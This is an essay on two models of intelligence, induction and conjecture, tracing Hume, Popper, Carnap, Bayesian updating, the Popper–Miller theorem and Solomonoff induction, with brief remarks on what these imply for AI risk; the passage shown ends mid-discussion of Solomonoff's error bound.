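# Induction or explanation: two models of intelligence and what they imply for AI risk

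## The two models of intelligence and the questions they answer

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, but two accounts of it recur. One treats intelligence as induction, in which a mind uses observations to predict what comes next. The other treats it as conjecture, in which a mind guesses how some part of the world works and then looks for reasons to reject the guess. The inductive account grew out of probability theory and underlies much of the mathematics of machine learning. The conjectural account comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who began publishing on it in the 1930s, and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, who extended it from science to minds in general.

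The worry about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them and suffer a catastrophe. A theory of intelligence bears on this worry because it determines what "more capable" means, whether present methods lead to such systems, and whether a system could understand the world very well and still pursue a harmful goal.

### A doctor who extrapolates and a doctor who guesses

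Suppose a doctor must decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to send home. She has records of the age, other illnesses and survival of several thousand earlier patients. She finds the ones most like her current patient and expects him to fare as they did. This is induction, which means inferring general claims or future cases from observed cases that are taken to support them. Dictionaries tend to define induction as inferring a general law from particular instances, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* rejects as too narrow. The doctor's conclusion is a prediction, a claim about something she has not yet observed, and it can be right even if she doesn't know why.

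Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for this model in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, where they treat science as one kind of induction. In their view, scientists build models of past data and find them satisfying, but someone who only wants to make good decisions needs only the predictions. They suggest that intelligence at its best may simply be the best possible induction combined with the best possible choice of actions.

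*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* recounts the history of a forecasting model that researchers built for pneumonia patients in 1997. A 2015 study found that patients with asthma in the data were more likely to survive than the rest. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care saved them. But a doctor who used the forecast to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

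A colleague who works the other way would start from the oddity that asthma seems to help. He guesses that intensive care, not asthma, makes the difference. If he is right, asthmatics who stayed on an ordinary ward should have died more often than comparable patients without asthma on the same ward. He checks the records, and if they do not show this, he drops the guess and tries another. Such a guess is a conjecture, an idea that someone proposes without proof and keeps only while it survives criticism and tests. This conjecture is also an explanation, a claim about what exists and how it works that accounts for what people observe, often in terms of things they do not observe.

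The researchers had trained their model to estimate survival under the usual hospital care, and it did that well. *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology* draws the lesson that an accurate prediction does not show that a model has learned a causal mechanism. An inductivist can reply that the records lacked patients whom doctors had sent home, and that with enough of them the model would have extrapolated correctly. That is true, but nobody would send asthmatics home with pneumonia to collect the data. The explanation gives an answer for a situation that the records do not cover.

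The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis faced a harder version of the same problem in Vienna in 1846. Women were dying of childbed fever in large numbers in the maternity clinic where doctors trained, while the death rate in the midwives' training clinic stayed around 3 to 4 per cent, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Semmelweis noticed that the two clinics used different positions for labour, but copying the midwives' position did not reduce the deaths. Then a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a scalpel cut at an autopsy, and his body showed signs of disease similar to those in the dead women. Semmelweis guessed that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room on their hands. He introduced chlorine hand washing in the middle of May 1847, according to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*. Mortality dropped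 markedly, as Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran show in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*.

Supporters of either model can cite Semmelweis as an example. He compared clinics and reasoned from a similarity between corpses, which looks like induction, but the idea of particles on hands was not in any table of deaths, and he had to think of it. The results of his test were also mixed. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* points out that the death rate was up again from September to November 1847. Semmelweis kept his conjecture anyway. If he had followed a rule of dropping any guess at its first bad result, he would have abandoned the right idea.

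### Hume's problem

The extrapolating doctor assumes that new patients will resemble old ones. In a 1739 book, and again more briefly in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies that assumption. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma, with bread as the example. Every loaf of a certain appearance has so far nourished the people who ate it, and they expect the next one to do the same. Hume asked what argument could take them from the old loaves to the new one.

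Pure reasoning cannot justify the inference from past loaves of bread to the next one. It can prove only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons whoever eats it. So no number of nourishing loaves entails anything about the next. Hume recognised only one other kind of argument, the appeal to experience. On that argument, nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far. But this is circular, because it extrapolates from the past to justify extrapolating from the past.

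Hume thought that habit leads people to expect bread to nourish them and that reason has no part in it. He did not want them to stop eating bread, and he thought they could not give up the expectation if they tried.

Philosophers have kept looking for a better justification of induction. P. F. Strawson thought the demand for one was confused, because being reasonable just means proportioning belief to evidence, so asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether the law of the land is legal. That may be so, but a point about the word "reasonable" does not help Hume's reader judge whether the next loaf is likely to nourish. Hans Reichenbach offered a more limited defense. If an event has a stable long-run frequency, someone who keeps projecting the frequency observed so far will eventually come close to it. But as Henderson notes, this guarantee sets no limit on how wrong the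 method may be tomorrow, and many stranger rules come with the same guarantee. Popper accepted Hume's whole argument and denied that science uses inductive inferences at all.

The problem is also practical, because the past contains many regularities and only some of them continue. Deutsch gives the example of the calendar. He had seen years beginning with "19" on thousands of consecutive days, but he was not surprised when they started to begin with "20". In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that only a naive method would have failed here. A learner that knew some arithmetic, or had seen how people number things in general, would have expected the year 2000. These readers seem to be right about the calendar, but they concede that the run of "19"s did not by itself determine what to expect, and they don't explain how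 the learner acquired the wider knowledge that did.

### Bayes' rule

Most modern defenders of induction do not claim that evidence entails a conclusion. They claim that it makes the conclusion more probable, and their main tool is a rule named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on it appeared after his death in the 1760s:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is some evidence. The prior, *P(H)*, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered. The likelihood, *P(E | H)*, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *P(E)* is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the listed hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, *P(H | E)*, is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Bayesian updating means revising the probabilities of listed hypotheses in this way.

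Say the doctor thinks her patient's pneumonia is either bacterial or viral and gives each a probability of 0.5. A test comes back positive in 0.8 of bacterial cases and 0.2 of viral ones, and this patient tests positive. The probability of a positive result was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so

$$P(\text{bacterial}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.5}=0.8$$

and the viral hypothesis falls to 0.2. She can now predict as well. If repeat tests err independently, the chance that another one comes back positive is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. She gets that number without ever deciding which hypothesis is true, which is what Rathmanner and Hutter have in mind when they put predictions before models.

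The doctor had to supply the prior and the list of hypotheses herself, because the rule gave her neither. If she had started with a probability of 0.1 for bacteria, the same positive test would have raised it only to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior determined by reason alone. The list of hypotheses also limits what she can conclude. If a fungus caused the illness, she would still divide all the probability between bacteria and viruses, and no test result could raise the probability of a fungus above zero. She could reserve some probability for "something else", as some Bayesians advise, but she still wouldn't know what the other cause might be or which test results to expect from it.

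The arithmetic doesn't answer Hume's question either. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every possible underlying proportion is equally probable at the start, the probability of another success after *n* successes in *N* trials is (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2). If a hundred loaves out of a hundred have been nourishing, the probability that the next one will be is 101/102, or about 0.99. The derivation is sound, but it treats loaves as draws from an urn whose contents never change, and Hume was asking whether nature resembles such an urn. Many Bayesians accept this and regard their rule as a kind of logic for working out what follows from a prior and the evidence, much as deduction is a way of working out what follows from axioms.

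### Four questions that the dispute runs together

People who argue about induction and AI are often addressing different questions. The oldest is whether evidence can support a theory. A Bayesian says yes, relative to a prior, and points to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Deutsch says no. He accepts Bayes' theorem, which he called "true enough" when Walker interviewed him in *Against Bayesianism*. But he rejects a philosophy built on it, in which knowledge grows as people raise their degree of belief in true theories. He thinks a test can only count against a theory, and that passing one doesn't make the theory more probable.

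Bayes' rule doesn't explain where new theories come from, because it begins with the hypotheses already listed. Deutsch's main complaint in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) is that updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but thinking also has to produce guesses that nobody has had before. One participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that creativity is just search through possible ideas, made quicker by experience. Another called that correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Both sides can agree that a mind searches, but that doesn't explain how it finds a good idea among so many bad ones.

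Another question is whether thought aims at prediction or understanding. Rathmanner and Hutter choose prediction, at least for a reasoner who wants to act well. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create understanding. The pneumonia records suggest that the difference matters mainly when someone wants to change how patients are treated, because a forecast made under one policy may be useless under another. A Bayesian can also want understanding, and can include causal hypotheses among those being considered. So a person's answer to this question does not determine their view on whether evidence can support theories or where theories come from.

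Conclusions about the danger of AI need premises beyond these models of intelligence, as Deutsch's own reasoning shows. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a program that creates explanations as people do, whereas others use the term for any system that matches human performance across most tasks. He grants that AGIs in his sense "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are". He is still calm about them because he thinks that people brought up in an open society, human or artificial, have no inherent tendency to violence, and that better hardware will speed up human thought along with the machines'. Those are claims about upbringing and computers, and Hume's problem has no bearing on either. Someone could accept everything Popper wrote about science and still be alarmed by a machine that guesses and tests faster than its makers, and a convinced inductivist could think a pure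 forecaster harmless because it takes no actions.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how quickly the questions merge. (The "rationalists" are a community, centred on LessWrong, that favours Bayesian reasoning and did much to popularise fears about AI.) The post's author, a convert to Deutsch's views, begins by claiming that Einstein did not calculate relativity from examples. The post then claims that language models, which learn from text, cannot originate explanations, that enlarging them will not produce a superintelligence, and finally that a real AGI would be a moral peer.

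Even if the point about Einstein is correct, finding out whether training on text can produce a system that conjectures requires examining such systems. Systems that cannot conjecture might still do great damage with ideas that people have already had. The moral conclusion depends on the view that a mind with better explanations of the world will also see why murder is wrong. A reader could reject that view while agreeing with Popper on every point of scientific method.

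## Popper against inductive logic, 1934 to the 1980s

Popper's account of scientific method began with his annoyance at theories that nothing could refute. As a student in Vienna in 1919, he did social work with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. In his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalls telling Adler about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

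Popper objected that Adler's theory fitted everything. Under that theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child both feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so the stars around the sun should appear shifted slightly outward during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. If the photographs had clearly shown no shift, they would have contradicted the theory.

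Popper concluded that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it. Falsification means showing that a theory is false by means of such an observation. He did not think that unscientific theories were meaningless, and he expected some of what Freud and Adler had noticed to find its way into a testable psychology one day. He was harder on the followers of Marx, whose early predictions about revolution were testable and, in Popper's view, failed. They reinterpreted the theory until nothing could count against it. (He also had a separate argument against theories of history, that nobody can predict what people will come to know.)

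### One black swan

Popper developed these ideas into a general account in a German book of 1934, published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). It starts from an asymmetry. No number of white swans entails that all swans are white, but a single black swan entails that the law is false. This refutation is ordinary deduction. If a theory is true, its predictions are true, so a false prediction means the theory is false. Popper could therefore accept Hume's argument and still hold that scientists learn from observation. In his wider philosophy, which he called critical rationalism, evidence never supports a theory; the theory can only survive criticism or fail it.

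The asymmetry applies to universal laws and is reversed for claims that something exists, since one sighting proves that there is a black swan but no failed search disproves it. The asymmetry is also between statements, so scientists still have to decide whether to accept a report that a particular bird was a black swan. Popper agreed that they accept such reports provisionally and can be wrong.

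Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had passed the tests it faced. Corroboration is a record of past tests, and their severity matters more than their number. A test is severe if people who did not know the theory would have expected a different result. The eclipse photographs therefore count for a good deal, while another thousand white swans on an English river count for almost nothing.

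Popper argued that corroboration is not a probability. The more a theory rules out, the more information it gives about the world and the more ways it can be wrong. A scientist who valued high probability above everything else would therefore claim as little as possible. For example, "all planets move in ellipses" entails "all planets move in closed curves", so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second, but it is the better theory to test.

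Popper also denied that science starts from observation. He once told physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. The doctor's pneumonia records also depend on a choice about what to observe, because somebody decided to record the patients' ages and other illnesses but not their surnames or the weather.

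David Miller, a philosopher at Warwick and Popper's collaborator, takes this further in *Machine Guessing* (2011). He argues that no event repeats in every respect, so nobody can notice a repetition without first sorting events into types. An animal that does something and then finds food could do "the same thing" again by making the same movement, going to the same place or waiting for the same time of day, and the original experience does not settle which. Miller allows that animals inherit some expectations, but he doesn't believe that people inherit all their general ideas, and he thinks the rest begin as guesses.

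An inductivist can accept most of this. A Bayesian also needs a prior and a list of hypotheses before she can learn anything from the data. She and Popper still disagree about whether evidence can make a hypothesis more credible once the types and hypotheses are in place.

### Carnap's degrees of confirmation

Rudolf Carnap thought that evidence could partly support a hypothesis, and that logic could be used to measure how much. Carnap, a German philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, worked mostly on inductive logic from 1942 until his death in 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Deductive logic identifies the cases in which evidence guarantees a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap proposed to measure support that falls short of a guarantee. A degree of confirmation of 3/4 means that the hypothesis holds in three quarters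 of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, with each possibility weighted by some rule.

The rule for counting possibilities makes all the difference. Imagine a world of four swans, each of them white or not, which can be arranged in sixteen ways. If each arrangement counts equally, then after three white swans the chance that the fourth is white is 1/2, and it would also have been 1/2 after three black ones. Carnap rejected this rule because anyone who followed it would never learn from experience. His alternative gives equal weight to each possible number of white swans, from none to four, so that each number gets 1/5. It then divides that fifth equally among the arrangements with that number. Only one arrangement has four white swans, and it keeps the whole 1/5. Four arrangements have exactly three, and each gets 1/20. After three white swans, the probability that the fourth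 is white as well is

$$\frac{1/5}{1/5+1/20}=\frac{4}{5}$$

With a single property such as whiteness, this gives the same answer as Laplace's formula for the loaves of bread. With more properties, Carnap's formula for the probability that the next individual has a given property is (*s*₁ + *w*) / (*s* + *k*), where *s* is the number of individuals observed so far, *s*₁ is the number of those that had the property, *k* is the number of most specific kinds that the language can distinguish, and *w* is the number of those kinds that the property covers. The probability starts at *w*/*k*, which depends only on the language, and moves towards the observed frequency as observations accumulate.

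Carnap's weighting favours uniform worlds from the start. He accepted Hume's basic point and did not claim to have proved that the world is uniform. He defended his rule by its consequences, and by 1952 he was offering a range of rules and comparing the choice among them to choosing a saw or a car.

The rule gives laws of nature little confirmation in a large world. If *s* swans have been seen in a world of *N* swans, and all were white, the degree of confirmation of "all swans are white" is (*s* + 1) / (*N* + 1). A hundred white swans in a world of a million give about 0.0001, and in an infinite world the figure is zero, however many swans anyone has seen. Popper had raised this difficulty for probabilistic logics in 1934. Carnap responded that people don't need laws to be probable. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable means that his bridge will not be an exception, not that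 the law holds everywhere for all time. The degree of confirmation for one new case, such as this bridge, can be close to 1.

Carnap also put predictions before theories, as Rathmanner and Hutter would do much later. This is a reasonable answer for swans but a less convincing one for bridges, because an engineer with a new design has no series of similar bridges to extrapolate from and needs the laws of mechanics to judge which earlier structures were similar in the ways that matter. Jaakko Hintikka and others later built systems of inductive logic that avoided giving universal laws zero probability.

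Hilary Putnam found a more general limit in 1963. He proved that for any computable rule of a certain kind, which includes Carnap's, there is a computable hypothesis that the rule never comes to accept, even though every observation agrees with it. As a way out, he suggested letting the verdict depend on which hypotheses scientists have actually proposed, and Carnap took the suggestion seriously. But this brings conjecture into inductive logic, because somebody has to do the proposing. (Ray Solomonoff was by then working on another version of formal induction, with computer programs as the hypotheses.)

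Miller draws a similar conclusion about machines that learn. He thinks their builders have guessed which procedures suit the task, so the machines are impressive engineering, but people can learn nothing about scientific method from them. That seems too quick, because if a machine with a fixed procedure did produce good new theories, people would learn how much of the guessing a procedure can do.

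### Grue

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show a problem with any purely formal rule of induction. Given a future date *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after *t*.

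After a hundred green emeralds, Carnap's formula gives a probability of 101/102 that the next will be green, if the language's only basic colour word is "green". If the only basic colour word is "grue", the formula gives the same probability that the next emerald will be grue, which after *t* means blue. The formula gives no reason to prefer either language. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't rule it out, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

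Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation depend on the language and regarded the choice of basic words as a separate, practical question. That keeps his system consistent, but it gives up much of the programme's appeal, which was that logic and the evidence alone would determine the prediction. Miller counts the puzzle in Popper's favour, since it shows there are endless ways to generalise from the same experience.

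Popper does not entirely escape the grue problem, though. Before *t*, the grue hypothesis has survived every test of emerald colour that the green hypothesis has, so the test results do not separate them. A Popperian can criticise the grue hypothesis on other grounds, for instance that it posits a change at *t* without explaining why anything should change then. This criticism is sensible, and Deutsch later emphasised it, but it is about explanation and goes beyond Popper's 1934 logic of refutation by counterexample.

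### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper and Miller published a short proof that probability theory leaves no room for induction. Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years, they remarked in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, and this one "strikes us both as pretty". It uses the Bayesians' own measure of support, which is the change that evidence *e* makes to the probability of a hypothesis *h*:

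$$s(h,e)=p(h\mid e)-p(h)$$

Any hypothesis *h* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker claims, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*", where *e* is the evidence. The first follows from *e* alone. The second is equivalent to "if *e*, then *h*", and it is the weakest claim that yields *h* when added to *e*.

For any two claims, their probabilities add up to the probability that both are true plus the probability that at least one is. Here both are true exactly when *h* is, and at least one is always true, since *e* is either true or false. So

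$$p(h\lor e)+p(h\lor\lnot e)=p(h)+1$$

The same equation holds when every probability is conditional on *e*. Subtracting one version from the other gives

$$s(h,e)=s(h\lor e,\,e)+s(h\lor\lnot e,\,e)$$

Since *e* entails "*h* or *e*", learning *e* raises the probability of that claim to 1, a rise of 1 − *p*(*h* ∨ *e*). For the conditional claim, the probability after learning *e* is just *p*(*h* | *e*). Beforehand it was 1 − *p*(*e*)(1 − *p*(*h* | *e*)), because the claim is false only when *e* is true and *h* is false. The difference is

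$$s(h\lor\lnot e,\,e)=-(1-p(h\mid e))(1-p(e))$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so this is never greater than zero.

Suppose someone draws one of ten tickets numbered 1 to 10. The hypothesis is that the number is 2 or 4, and the evidence is that it is even.

| Claim | Tickets that make it true | Before | After "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*: 2 or 4 | 2, 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| *h* or *e*: even | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
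| *h* or not-*e*: if even, then 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Popper and Miller read "*h* or not-*e*" as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Evidence never raises the probability of that part, so they concluded that all positive support is deductive. They called this result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability".

Nobody disputes the algebra, but the tickets show why the interpretation is doubtful. The conditional claim, "if even, then 2 or 4", started at 0.7 mainly because it is automatically true when the number is odd, as it is on five of the tickets. Learning that the number is even removed those five cases but gave no evidence against 2 or 4.

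Richard Jeffrey, who with I. J. Good replied to the proof in *Nature* in 1984, disputed the claim that "*h* or not-*e*" is what goes beyond the evidence. For example, the hypothesis that the number is 2 or 4 entails that it is below 5. The evidence does not contain that consequence, which follows only from the two parts together. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, objections of this kind led to an almost uniform rejection of Popper and Miller's definition. Popper and Miller conceded the facts in 1987, but said that critics still had to show positive support where hypothesis and evidence share no content, and that believers in induction had to define the excess content better. But Bayesians never claimed that such support was possible, and the equation above already rules it out.

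Michael Redhead raised another criticism in 1985. Donald Gillies defended the argument by calling the rise in the probability of "*h* or *e*" purely deductive support. On his reading, however, evidence can give deductive support to a hypothesis that it contradicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that the ticket is number 3. Learning that the number is even refutes this hypothesis but raises the probability of "3 or even" from 0.6 to 1.

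Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objected to the word "deductive". He constructed two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. The conditional claim loses 0.2 in both, but "*h* or *e*" gains 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The evidence therefore favours the hypothesis in the first case and counts against it in the second. Entailment has no degrees, so it cannot account for this difference, which comes from the prior probabilities. Eells argues that changing such probabilities in response to evidence is what Bayesians mean by induction.

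The swans illustrate his point. Under Carnap's weighting, seeing one white swan raises the probability that the next is white from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller would credit the whole rise to the claim that at least one of the two swans is white, which gains 1/3, while the claim that the second is white if the first is loses 1/6. The arithmetic is right, but a bet that the second swan is white is still more likely to win than before, and the Bayesian claimed only that. Popper's side can still point out that the increase comes from the weighting, since the probability would have stayed at 1/2 if all four arrangements of two swans had counted equally. So the theorem does not rule out inductive support, but it does not solve Hume's problem either. Howson, himself a Bayesian, wrote a book arguing that Hume's argument is correct.

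### When a prediction fails

Popper's own method faces a difficulty that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906 and the American philosopher W. V. Quine generalised in the 1950s. A theory rarely yields a prediction without further assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and what else is nearby. When the prediction fails, we can infer that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

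In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that all the planets were known. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the oddity in 1915.

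Popper knew that people can always save a theory by changing an assumption. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he describes scientists deducing predictions "with the help of other statements, previously accepted". His solution was a rule of conduct under which a change made only to escape refutation lowers the theory's scientific standing. He also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which results would count as a refutation. *Cracking the code and reading the invisible writing of Popperism* (2013), a post on a critical rationalist website, complains that critics confuse the logic of falsifiability with the practical difficulty of falsifying something.

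Both of Le Verrier's guesses satisfy Popper's rule, since each gave astronomers a specific place to look. The rule is useful because it requires guesses that can be checked in this way, though it could not have shown in advance that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. Blaming one assumption rather than another is itself a conjecture, and Semmelweis made such a conjecture when he persisted with hand washing through the bad autumn of 1847.

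Bayesians can do a little more here. Suppose an astronomer gives a probability of 0.9 to Newton's laws and 0.6 to the claim that the list of known planets is complete, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the observed discrepancy is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of Newton's laws only to 0.78 but that of the complete list to 0.13, so it is sensible to look for another planet. This reasoning supports Le Verrier's decision to explain Uranus's orbit by an unseen planet, but with the same probabilities it would also have supported looking for Vulcan, which does not exist.

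### Acting on a theory tomorrow

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a more practical objection. An engineer designing a bridge has to choose a theory to predict how it will hold up. But corroboration, as Popper defined it, measures only how a theory has done in past tests, not how it will do in future ones. Salmon argued that if corroboration gives the engineer no reason to expect a theory to succeed, he has no reason to consult it, and if it does, he is inferring future success from past success, which is induction.

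Popper accepted the first alternative and tried to make it less troubling. He said that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, because being rational means choosing the theory that has best stood up to criticism. In a passage that Miller quotes, he added that there can be "no good reasons" to expect this choice to succeed in practice. The philosopher Elie Zahar took this to mean that Popper had let irrationality into technology. Miller replies that Zahar is still asking for a justification, and that critical rationalists gave up all justifications, including inductive ones.

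In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Miller wrote that asking falsificationism to justify its own success was "utterly pointless". Jonathan Lieberson answered that he wanted reasons for adopting a method and had never asked for proof.

Lieberson seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Consider a theory on which steel bears its usual load until midnight and half as much afterwards. It has passed every test that ordinary mechanics has passed, yet no engineer would take it seriously. A Popperian can criticise it as an arbitrary addition that explains nothing, but unless that criticism is relevant to what the steel will do after midnight, it is hard to see why the engineer should care. Carnap has no foundation to offer either, since his confidence in the steel rests on a weighting he chose. He can, however, tell the engineer how confident to be given that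 weighting. An engineer deciding how much extra steel to pay for needs such a number, and a ranking of theories by the tests they have passed does not provide one.

### Bayesians who reject models

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi took a position between the two camps in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They use Bayes' rule constantly, but they deny that good statisticians work the way Carnap's successors describe, by listing the possible models and updating their probabilities until the true one becomes the most probable. In most real problems, everyone involved knows that the true model is not on the list.

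On their account, a statistician proposes a model, including a prior, and uses Bayes' rule to work out what the data imply if the model is right. They regard this step as deduction. She then checks the model by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data. If the two differ in an important way, she rejects or changes the model, and the check often suggests where to start changing it.

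The doctor who considered only bacteria and viruses shows why the check is needed. Suppose she again gives each a probability of 0.5, but now runs her test a hundred times, with independent errors, and gets fifty positives. Both hypotheses give this result the same very low probability, so Bayes' rule leaves each at 0.5. But if she simulates the tests, she will get about eighty positives if the cause is bacterial and about twenty if it is viral. Under either hypothesis, the chance of a count at least as far from the expected number as fifty is less than one in a billion.

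This is close to Popper in spirit, because the model faces a test it could fail, and passing would not prove it true. Unlike Popper, Gelman and Shalizi are willing to act on a model's probabilities as long as it keeps passing its checks, so they have the numbers the bridge engineer wanted. A stricter Bayesian could object that reserving some probability for "something else" would have given the doctor the same warning, though neither the check nor the reserved probability would have suggested the fungus.

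## Prediction as a definition of intelligence, 1960 to 2010

The doctor who listed only bacteria and viruses could never conclude that the cause was a fungus, however carefully she updated. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had studied under Carnap in Chicago, avoided this limit by starting with every hypothesis that a computer can express. He circulated the idea in a report in 1960 and published it at length in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, is an ideal predictor that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it in full, but it gave inductivists an exact description of perfect learning. In the 2000s, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg used it to define intelligence.

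### Hypotheses as programs

Solomonoff treated learning as continuing a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter explain how to fit other problems into this form. To forecast whether a pneumonia patient will survive, for example, one lists earlier patients' details and outcomes, adds the new patient's details at the end, and predicts what comes next. A computer can store the whole sequence as bits (0s and 1s). A hypothesis is then a program that prints a string of bits, and it fits the data if its output begins with the bits observed so far.

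Many programs fit any given data. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of an intelligence-test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. People who know both formulas still answer 10, because they prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit, a preference philosophers call Occam's razor.

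Solomonoff gave "simpler" an exact meaning. A program of *ℓ* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin once for each bit. After each observation the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with the data and leaves the other weights alone. The total weight of the programs that remain is

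$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *x* is the data so far, and *U* is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The condition *U*(*p*) = *x*∗ means that program *p* prints a string beginning with *x*, and *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits. (The sum skips programs that only add useless bits to the end of another.) To predict, the remaining programs vote according to their weights, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is

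$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Suppose that only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 14. The shorter one prints 1 next and the longer one prints 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94, to the next bit being 1. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and later predictions depend only on the longer one.

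Popper would not object to the elimination, since a program drops out only by making a false prediction. He would reject the weights, because they make one untested hypothesis sixteen times as credible as another. He too preferred simple theories, but because he thought they were easier to refute and therefore less probable. The two views conflict less than they appear to, though, because Popper's argument about ellipses and closed curves applies only where one claim entails the other. If two programs print different bits, neither entails the other, so the shorter one can be more probable without contradicting that argument.

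Rathmanner and Hutter try to derive the weights from indifference. If the machine ignores whatever follows a complete program, sixteen of the 16,384 strings of 14 bits begin with the 10-bit program, and only one is the 14-bit program. Treating all the strings alike produces the ratio of 16 to 1, which they regard as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. But they had to choose what to treat alike, as Carnap did with his swans. Treating the two possible next bits alike, instead of the strings of instructions, gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

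Solomonoff's method gives "all swans are white" a positive probability even in an infinite world, where Carnap's formula gave it zero. A program that prints "white" for ever is short, so it has a positive weight from the start. Using the example of black ravens, Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability of such a law approaches 1 as favourable cases accumulate, provided that a computable process generates the observations and no exception turns up.

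After *n* white swans in a row, the predictor assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−*K*(*n*)) to the next swan not being white, where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *n*. A round number has a short program, so this probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 white swans than after 982,093. This odd pattern resembles Goodman's grue, since "white until the millionth swan" has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the behaviour by arguing that simple numbers are more likely to matter in a structured world, and they point out that the probabilities are tiny.

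### What the error bound promises

Solomonoff's main theorem, from 1978, limits how wrong the predictor can be over an unending sequence. Let *μ* be the true source of the data, meaning the actual probability of each next bit given the bits before it. Its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*μ*), is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

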